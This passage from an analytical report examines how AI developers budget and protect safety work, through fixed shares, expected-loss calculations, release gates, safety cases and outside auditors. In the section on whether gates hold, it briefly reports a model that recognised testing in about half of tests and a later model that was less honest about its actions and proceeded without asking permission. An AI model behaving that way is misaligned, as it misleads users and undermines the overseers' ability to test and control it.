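The same changes would occur if managers had undervalued safety all along and an incident led them to value it more. In the earlier example of a developer with 100 units of compute, managers credited safety work with 0.3 of its value and gave it 10 units. If an incident leads them to credit it with 0.6, they raise its allocation to about 18. They would also raise it to about 18 if 0.3 had been the right weight and the danger then doubled. An outsider would see the same increase in both cases, although safety work was short of compute beforehand only in the first.

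Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. According to Mathur, Amodei said this was typical of what AI tools for finding vulnerabilities were uncovering across the industry. If so, the total may not be a sign of earlier underfunding, because a new tool revealed problems that no reasonable number of engineers would have found before. Knowing how many of the issues were serious and how many Anthropic's security staff had already reported would help show whether there was a large backlog of neglected work, which would be evidence of underfunding, but neither number is public.

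Reputation could also have played a part. Fortune describes OpenAI and Anthropic as competing to appear more attentive to safety without losing customers to a more capable model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for a particular responsible practice, those companies become much more interested in adopting it. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Anthropic's share price also rose 15.9 percent on the day Amodei announced the training delay, though the rise could have had other causes.

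Competition over safety rewards work that outsiders can see. A recruit can praise a waiting period or a published risk report, but probably can't tell whether a company has halved its search for hidden aims in its models. Competition might therefore increase safety's share of a company's resources while shifting those resources towards visible work, much as American nursing homes improved only on the published quality measures. The published accounts of Anthropic's staff moves group alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards together, so they don't show how many people joined each area.

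Managers can later move resources back out of safety work. The increase in safety's share was probably a response to public pressure if it reverses while models keep getting more capable. Managers have probably come to value safety work more if the share stays high through a year with little such pressure. Anthropic's July estimate could be a useful baseline because it predates the staff moves and because, Mint reports, the company plans to publish its measurements regularly.

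Even a long series of figures from Anthropic might not show how a budget ceiling affects safety work. Anthropic and OpenAI moved people and chips within their existing budgets, and neither is publicly known to have changed its rule for dividing them. No published series covers safety's share at any AI developer before and after such a change. The most informative case would be a developer that published safety's share, broken down by kind of safety work, both before and after it began reserving compute for safety.

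## How safety budgets are set and protected

No developer is publicly known to have reserved a fixed share of its compute for safety and kept to it long enough to measure the result. Arguments for any method of setting a safety budget therefore rest on predictions of how it would change managers' choices and on how similar rules have worked outside AI. The methods in use or under discussion differ most in who decides how much safety work is enough.

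### Bidding for a common pool

Under the simplest method, teams request compute or staff, and a senior manager or committee ranks the requests and approves them until the resources run out. OpenAI's quarterly budgets and "flex" requests worked roughly like this. The method's main advantage is speed. If a safety team finds that a model conceals some of its actions, the committee can give the team more chips the next day, even though nobody had forecast the need.

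The weakness is that a team may need resources to get the evidence that would justify them, as happened to the Columbia engineers. Research funders often deal with this by awarding small sums on thin evidence and larger ones after a pilot. A developer could do the same. This would help when a pilot can produce a striking result, but much less in a search for hidden aims, where even a well-run pilot will often find nothing.

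A committee could also rank safety requests only against each other, so that they no longer compete with, for example, requests to develop a new training method. But someone must then decide how much compute to set aside for safety, which means that safety and capability work no longer draw on a common pool.

### A fixed share

The best-known proposal for a fixed share comes from Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers in *Science* in 2024. According to Gan's summary, they called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Anthropic's safety work took about 6 percent of its research compute in the one week the company measured, so that share would have to grow more than fivefold to reach a third. The comparison is rough because budgets also include salaries, and "ethical use" covers work that Anthropic may not have counted.

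The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, proposes that the US government enforce two minimums on how developers use their compute. Developers would have to use at least 70 percent to serve outside customers. The minimum for safety research would start at around 5 percent and rise to around 25 percent.

These are shares of all compute, whereas Bengio and his co-authors wanted a share of research spending. If safety gets a third of research spending, capability work still gets twice as much as safety. If customers get 70 percent of all compute and safety gets 25 percent, capability work gets the remaining 5 percent, a fifth of safety's share. The AI Futures Project mainly aims to slow AI development, and safety research is partly a use for the chips that a slowdown would free.

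A legal minimum requires a definition of safety research that a regulator can apply. The AI Futures Project expects this to be very difficult, since most research will probably mix safety and capability, and the company will know far more about it than the regulator. It proposes requiring companies to publish the results of everything they run on the compute reserved for safety, along with most of the code. A company that used this compute for capability research would pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors. Auditors would then mainly check that the company had published the work.

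The share would start low enough to do little harm even if companies spent all of it on capability. The government would raise it only once the arrangement seemed to produce more safety progress than capability progress. Companies could also meet the requirement by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits.

A fixed share is easy to state, and it stops managers from cutting safety work whenever capability work looks more profitable. But a third and a quarter are round numbers that weren't calculated from what the work would achieve. The right share could be much lower for a company that sells small, weak models and higher for one about to train a model that can do its own research.

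### Spending set by expected loss

A company could instead work out what an accident would cost it and how much of that loss safety spending would prevent. Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb set out the standard version of this calculation for computer security in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002). A company's expected loss is the probability of a successful attack multiplied by the damage, so a 10 percent chance of losing $100 million is an expected loss of $10 million.

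Security spending lowers the probability of a successful attack, with diminishing returns. In one of the two families of cases that Gordon and Loeb studied, each further dollar removes the same percentage of whatever risk remains. If E is the expected loss without any spending and z is the amount spent, the loss that remains is

remaining loss = E × e^(−kz)

where k is how effective the spending is. The company should keep spending until one more dollar prevents exactly one dollar of loss. That point is z = ln(kE)/k, which as a fraction of the expected loss is

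z/E = ln(kE) / (kE)

The quantity kE is also the loss that the first dollar prevents. The fraction on the right never exceeds 1/e, or about 37 percent, which it reaches when kE is about 2.72. If the expected loss is $10 million, the company should therefore never spend more than about $3.7 million.

| Loss prevented by the first dollar | Best spending | Expected loss that remains |
|---|---|---|
| $1 or less | Nothing | $10 million |
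| $2 | $3.5 million | $5 million |
| $2.72 | $3.7 million | $3.7 million |
| $10 | $2.3 million | $1 million |
| $100 | $0.5 million | $0.1 million |

The best amount to spend is low at both ends of the table, because security work that achieves little isn't worth buying and very effective security work solves most of the problem for little money.

Gordon and Loeb found that the best spending is also at most 37 percent of the expected loss in their other family of cases. They left open whether this limit holds in general. In 2006 Jan Willemson showed that it doesn't, by constructing a case that meets all their conditions but in which the best spending reaches 50 percent of the expected loss. When he loosened the conditions slightly, the best spending could get arbitrarily close to 100 percent. Kjell Hausken published further exceptions the same year. Yuliy Baryshnikov later proved that the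 limit does hold for a broad class of cases, roughly those in which each further dollar removes no larger a percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before.

The limit can fail when that condition doesn't hold. Suppose that every $0.9 million of spending removes $1 million of the original $10 million loss until none is left. Each dollar then prevents about $1.11 of loss, so the company should spend the full $9 million, or 90 percent of that loss.

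Protecting a model from theft is close to the problem Gordon and Loeb had in mind, and a developer could reasonably budget for it this way. The search for hidden aims fits badly because half a search may provide much less than half the protection, and the 37 percent limit can fail in such cases. The developer also has to guess the probability of an accident. If the damage would be $10 billion, a guess of 0.1 percent gives a limit of $3.7 million, while a guess of 1 percent gives $37 million. Since nobody can prove the lower guess wrong, a manager who doubts that safety work is worth much can choose it.

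The calculation also counts only losses to the company. A company can't lose more than it is worth, so damage beyond that point adds nothing to its expected loss, however many people it harms.

A regulator could avoid part of this problem by limiting risk directly and letting companies find out what compliance costs. The AI Futures Project suggests a ceiling on each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. Several outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk, and the government would use a weighted average. The project's example allows each of three companies about 1 percent a month, which it admits is enormously high. American aviation rules, by comparison, allow a catastrophic failure no more than once in a billion flight hours.

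Under a ceiling on estimated risk, companies would take whatever precautions lowered their estimate, including those that a share of compute doesn't measure, such as giving one named person the power to withdraw a misbehaving model. But they would put pressure on the assessors, and the AI Futures Project concedes that the ceiling might not give companies enough reason to do long-run safety research. A project that produces results in three years doesn't lower next month's estimate, so the rule could crowd out some of the work that is hardest to measure.

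### Release gates

Under a release gate, a company may not continue training or release a model until it meets stated safety conditions. The leading developers' safety policies contain such conditions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that these policies provide for halting development and deployment when a developer's safeguards are too weak for the risks.

A release gate gives even managers who care only about capability a reason to fund safety work, because they can't release anything without it. Suppose a company has 100 units to spend, and the gate requires safety spending to be at least a quarter of capability spending. A manager who wants as much capability work as possible will spend 80 on capability and 20 on safety, because spending more on capability would leave too little for the required safety work.

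The table applies four rules to the earlier example of a developer with 100 units, whose managers discount unproven claims and would give safety only 10 units without a rule. The fixed-amount rule resembles OpenAI's 2023 pledge, which didn't grow with the company.

| Rule | Safety at the start | After capability's return doubles | After the total budget doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common pool | 10 | 5.3 | 20 |
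| Fixed amount of 20 units | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Fixed share of 25 percent | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Gate at a quarter of capability work | 20 | 20 | 40 |

An expected-loss rule would leave safety's allocation unchanged in both cases unless somebody also revised the estimate of the loss.

Real gates test evidence rather than spending, and managers fund whatever the gates test. In the earlier example, managers with 10 safety units gave 7.5 to refusal-rate tests and 2.5 to the search for hidden aims. If a gate examines only refusal rates and passing it takes 20 units, a manager who cares only about release will spend 20 units on refusal rates and none on the search for hidden aims. Total safety spending doubles, but the search stops. If engineers then find a way to pass the same tests at half the cost, safety spending falls to 10 units, whether or not the model is any safer.

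A gate also needs a measure that determines when it closes, and a poor measure can leave it open at the wrong time. OpenAI has proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training, as a common yardstick for limits on AI development. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi's commentary on the proposal, objects that perplexity ignores everything developers do to a model after that stage. By OpenAI's own figures, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same despite nearly three years of progress between them, so a gate that closed at a given perplexity would have treated them as equally capable.

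### What OpenAI's safety cases would change

Passing a gate can require an argument instead of a score. Safety-critical industries use safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. Ideally, these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration and acknowledges that it is difficult to make such arguments as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

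According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, several of a company's senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the training run. The managers in charge of the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority safety alert within a set time, the run would pause automatically.

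The performance reviews would give the executives who allocate compute a personal reason to spend it on safety. The individual vetoes also help because they let any worried manager stop the training. With a common pool, by contrast, a single sceptical manager can be enough to refuse a safety team's request.

Hard-to-measure work should also count for more in a safety case than in a test score. To argue that a model has no hidden aims, a team has to explain how it looked for them, and a reviewer can reject the argument if the search was too shallow. The search is therefore valuable even when it finds nothing. But this depends on reviewers having the time and expertise to judge the search, and a busy reviewer could easily accept a large number of test results instead.

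A gate before training is also easier to enforce than one just before release. By release day, the company has paid for the training and may have promised the model to customers, so it has much more to lose by blocking the release. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and another before release to outside customers, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company said these requirements slowed its releases.

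### Whether gates hold

A company can remove a safety commitment that it set for itself. Anthropic's safety policy used to include a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 the company replaced the policy with one under which it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A company has the most to lose from pausing when a rival is close behind, so the exception covers most of the situations in which it would need a pledge to make it pause.

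OpenAI had made room for a similar exception a year earlier. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) notes that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. She also reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after safety testers had said they could not tell whether it was safe. The model could tell that it was being tested in about half of their tests, so its good behaviour was weak evidence of safety. A rule that allows release unless somebody demonstrates danger will allow it in a case like this, while a rule that requires a convincing argument for safety should prevent it.

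OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after it did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems as saying that the model was less honest with users about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. The cancellation is evidence that internal tests can stop a release, but this was a relatively easy decision. The previous model was less than a month old, and the flaw made the new one a worse product as well as a more dangerous one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as normal business, since users would not have liked the model. It would be much harder to cancel a model that customers would love but that might have a hidden aim.

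Anthropic delayed its next training run in November, after dropping its pledge. Executives' wishes at the time seem to have mattered more than the policy. If so, a self-imposed gate will protect safety work only as long as the people in charge would have protected it anyway, though it can still make that protection more orderly and give staff something to cite in an argument.

A government could make the gate harder to remove, but it would need to know how a company is using its chips. Lifland argues that even a simple rule requiring approval before each training run fails if a company can train on chips the auditors don't know about.

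### Legal duties and outside funding

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter requires a company's management body to oversee the allocation of resources to the people responsible for managing the most serious risks. Those resources, which include staff, money, information and compute, must be appropriate to the risks.

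This duty is unusual in naming compute and in making top management responsible. But the code sets no minimum, and the word "appropriate" leaves the amount to the company's judgement unless a regulator challenges it. A company that gives safety 3 percent of its compute and one that gives it 20 percent could both claim to comply. In practice, the duty may mainly make executives write down a reason for the amount they chose, which a regulator could then question after an accident.

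The White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026 commits them to internal controls, independent auditors and a board committee, but Gan notes that it does not set an amount of compute for safety research.

Outside evaluators can do some safety work that the company's budget committee does not control. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes that qualified third parties be required to test the most powerful models for four kinds of danger, including loss of control. The government would be able to block a model that failed. The evaluators could be a public agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

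Who pays these evaluators may matter as much as who authorises them. The best evidence comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), in which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe an experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. The plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and those auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants went on to pollute less.

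The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the payment alone. Auditors could also recheck a reading with the same instrument, and there is no comparable check for hidden aims. Still, if a central fund charged every developer a fee and assigned the evaluators, evaluators would lose an obvious reason to go easy on a client. They would still need access to the company's models and chips, which the company can ration as easily as money.

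### Does protected money add anything?

A protected allocation increases safety work only if managers don't take back an equal amount somewhere else. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute, its managers want 10 percent to go to safety, and a foundation gives the safety team 5 units on top of its 10. Managers can reach their preferred share of the new total, 10.5 units, by withdrawing 4.5 of their own. The gift then adds half a unit to safety work and 4.5 to everything else. Reserving the 5 donated units for safety doesn't prevent this, because managers can withdraw from the 10 units safety already had.

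Economists have studied the same problem in grants from central to local governments. In theory, a dollar of grant money should raise local public spending by only 5 to 10 cents, about as much as a dollar of extra local income does. In a 1995 review, James Hines and Richard Thaler found that most estimates were far higher, from about 25 cents to a full dollar. Economists call this the flypaper effect, because the money sticks where it lands.

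Later studies with better methods found that grants raised spending on their intended purpose by less than earlier work had suggested. Brian Knight pointed out in 2002 that American states that value roads highly may also be good at winning federal road grants, which would make the grants look more effective than they are. After allowing for this, he found that states cut their own road spending by almost as much as they received. In 2004, Nora Gordon studied Title I, the federal programme for schools with many poor pupils. School spending rose at first when a district's grant rose, but within three years local governments had cut their own contributions enough to offset much of the gain, despite rules forbidding districts to use the grant to replace their own money.

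For AI developers, the timing in Gordon's study is the most useful part. A new safety reserve might well raise safety spending in its first year, when it gets the most attention, and then lose most of its effect as managers adjust the budgets around it. A company with one interchangeable pool of chips can probably adjust much faster than a school district. But managers can't offset a minimum well above what they would choose, because safety has no other compute for them to withdraw. If a company wanted to give safety 6 percent of its compute, a 5 percent minimum would change nothing, but a 25 percent minimum would force it to give more.

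Managers can still meet a high minimum by relabelling existing work. Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute and labels 10 of them as safety work. Another 8 go to dual-purpose projects, such as tools for tracing a model's errors, which the lab has always counted as capability work. If a new rule requires 18 percent for safety, the lab can comply by relabelling those 8 units, without changing how it uses any of its compute. It can do this honestly because the projects do help with safety.

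One way to prevent this is to limit capability work instead of setting a minimum for safety. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) counts any work that improves capability as capability work, even if it also improves safety. Relabelling the 8 units would then gain the lab nothing. But a limit on capability work doesn't determine where the freed chips go. In the proposal's example, capability research falls from 64 to 19 percent of compute. Of the 45 percentage points this frees, 32 go to customers and only 7 to other research, including safety.

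Under the strict count, a company has a reason to abandon safety projects that also make its models more useful, and some of the best safety research may be of that kind. How a limit treats this mixed work matters a good deal. In Gan's model, a regulator gained more from knowing whether safety work also advances capability than from knowing whether it is unproductive.

Another remedy is random checks. In the fuller version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest that companies publish descriptions of about 30 non-capability projects with each report, drawn at random in proportion to the compute they use. If a company had mislabelled 5 percent of its reported non-capability compute, a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabelled project about 79 percent of the time. In the lab above, where 8 of the 18 units are relabelled, around 13 of the 30 projects would come from the disputed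 group. Outsiders would still have to recognise mislabelled projects from short descriptions.

Dean and Larsen think thorough auditing could limit the error in such reports to about 6 percent, even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6 percent of all compute, the error would be tolerable for a limit on capability work, which is usually the largest category. But it would exceed the 4 percent that their example company uses for all non-capability research, so a small minimum share for safety would be almost impossible to check.

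### The case against protection

A protected budget can waste resources that other teams need. In the 100-unit example, if managers were wrong to discount the safety team's claims, the best allocation for safety was 25 units. A 25 percent minimum then recovers the value the company had been losing, equivalent to about 9 percent of its budget. But if the managers had valued safety work correctly, the best allocation was 10 units, and the same minimum loses the company as much value as a 7 percent budget cut would. Whether to protect the money therefore depends mostly on how much one trusts the managers' estimates.

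If the managers are wrong, any minimum between 10 and about 45 units leaves the company better off than their own choice would, so the minimum doesn't need to be set precisely. The range is this wide partly because the example assumes that safety teams always have another project worth doing. A team that has run out of good ideas, or of people to carry them out, will waste the extra chips.

A team that must spend its money or lose it is more likely to waste it. Jeffrey Liebman and Neale Mahoney found in 2017 that American federal agencies, whose budgets expire at the end of the year, spent 4.9 times as much in the last week as in an average week. The information technology projects they bought in that rush received much lower quality ratings. The Justice Department could carry unspent technology money into the next year, and its year-end projects did not show the same drop in quality.

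Unused chip time can't be saved, but a safety team could lend its idle chips to a capability team in quiet months and get the hours back when a new model needs urgent study. This would also make a fixed share of chip time less rigid. A capability team with a launch coming up might not return the hours on time, so someone outside both teams would have to enforce the agreement.

Lending does not fix a share that stays wrong for years. Gan's results suggest that safety should get a large share early and a smaller one later, but a developer that expects its strongest models to be the most dangerous might want the opposite. A constant share suits neither plan, but a company that reviews its protected share every quarter has nearly returned to a common pool.

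Protecting a safety budget can also separate safety staff from the models they study. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this risk in its own proposal: if companies have to publish what they do with safety compute, they will be reluctant to use their latest code and methods in safety experiments, because competitors would learn from them. Safety researchers might then have a quarter of the company's chips but only an outdated model to run on them. The project would therefore let companies withhold some code, such as code that reveals a model's design, and let researchers ask the auditors for further exceptions. These exceptions would make the experiments more realistic, but they would also make the rule easier to evade.

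The investigators of the Columbia shuttle accident wanted NASA's safety staff to have their own funding and still take part in decisions about the shuttle. The equivalent at an AI developer would be a safety team with chips that nobody else can take and the same access to new models as the people who train them. That access is hard to guarantee through a budget because it depends on capability teams sharing unfinished work with colleagues who might recommend stopping it.
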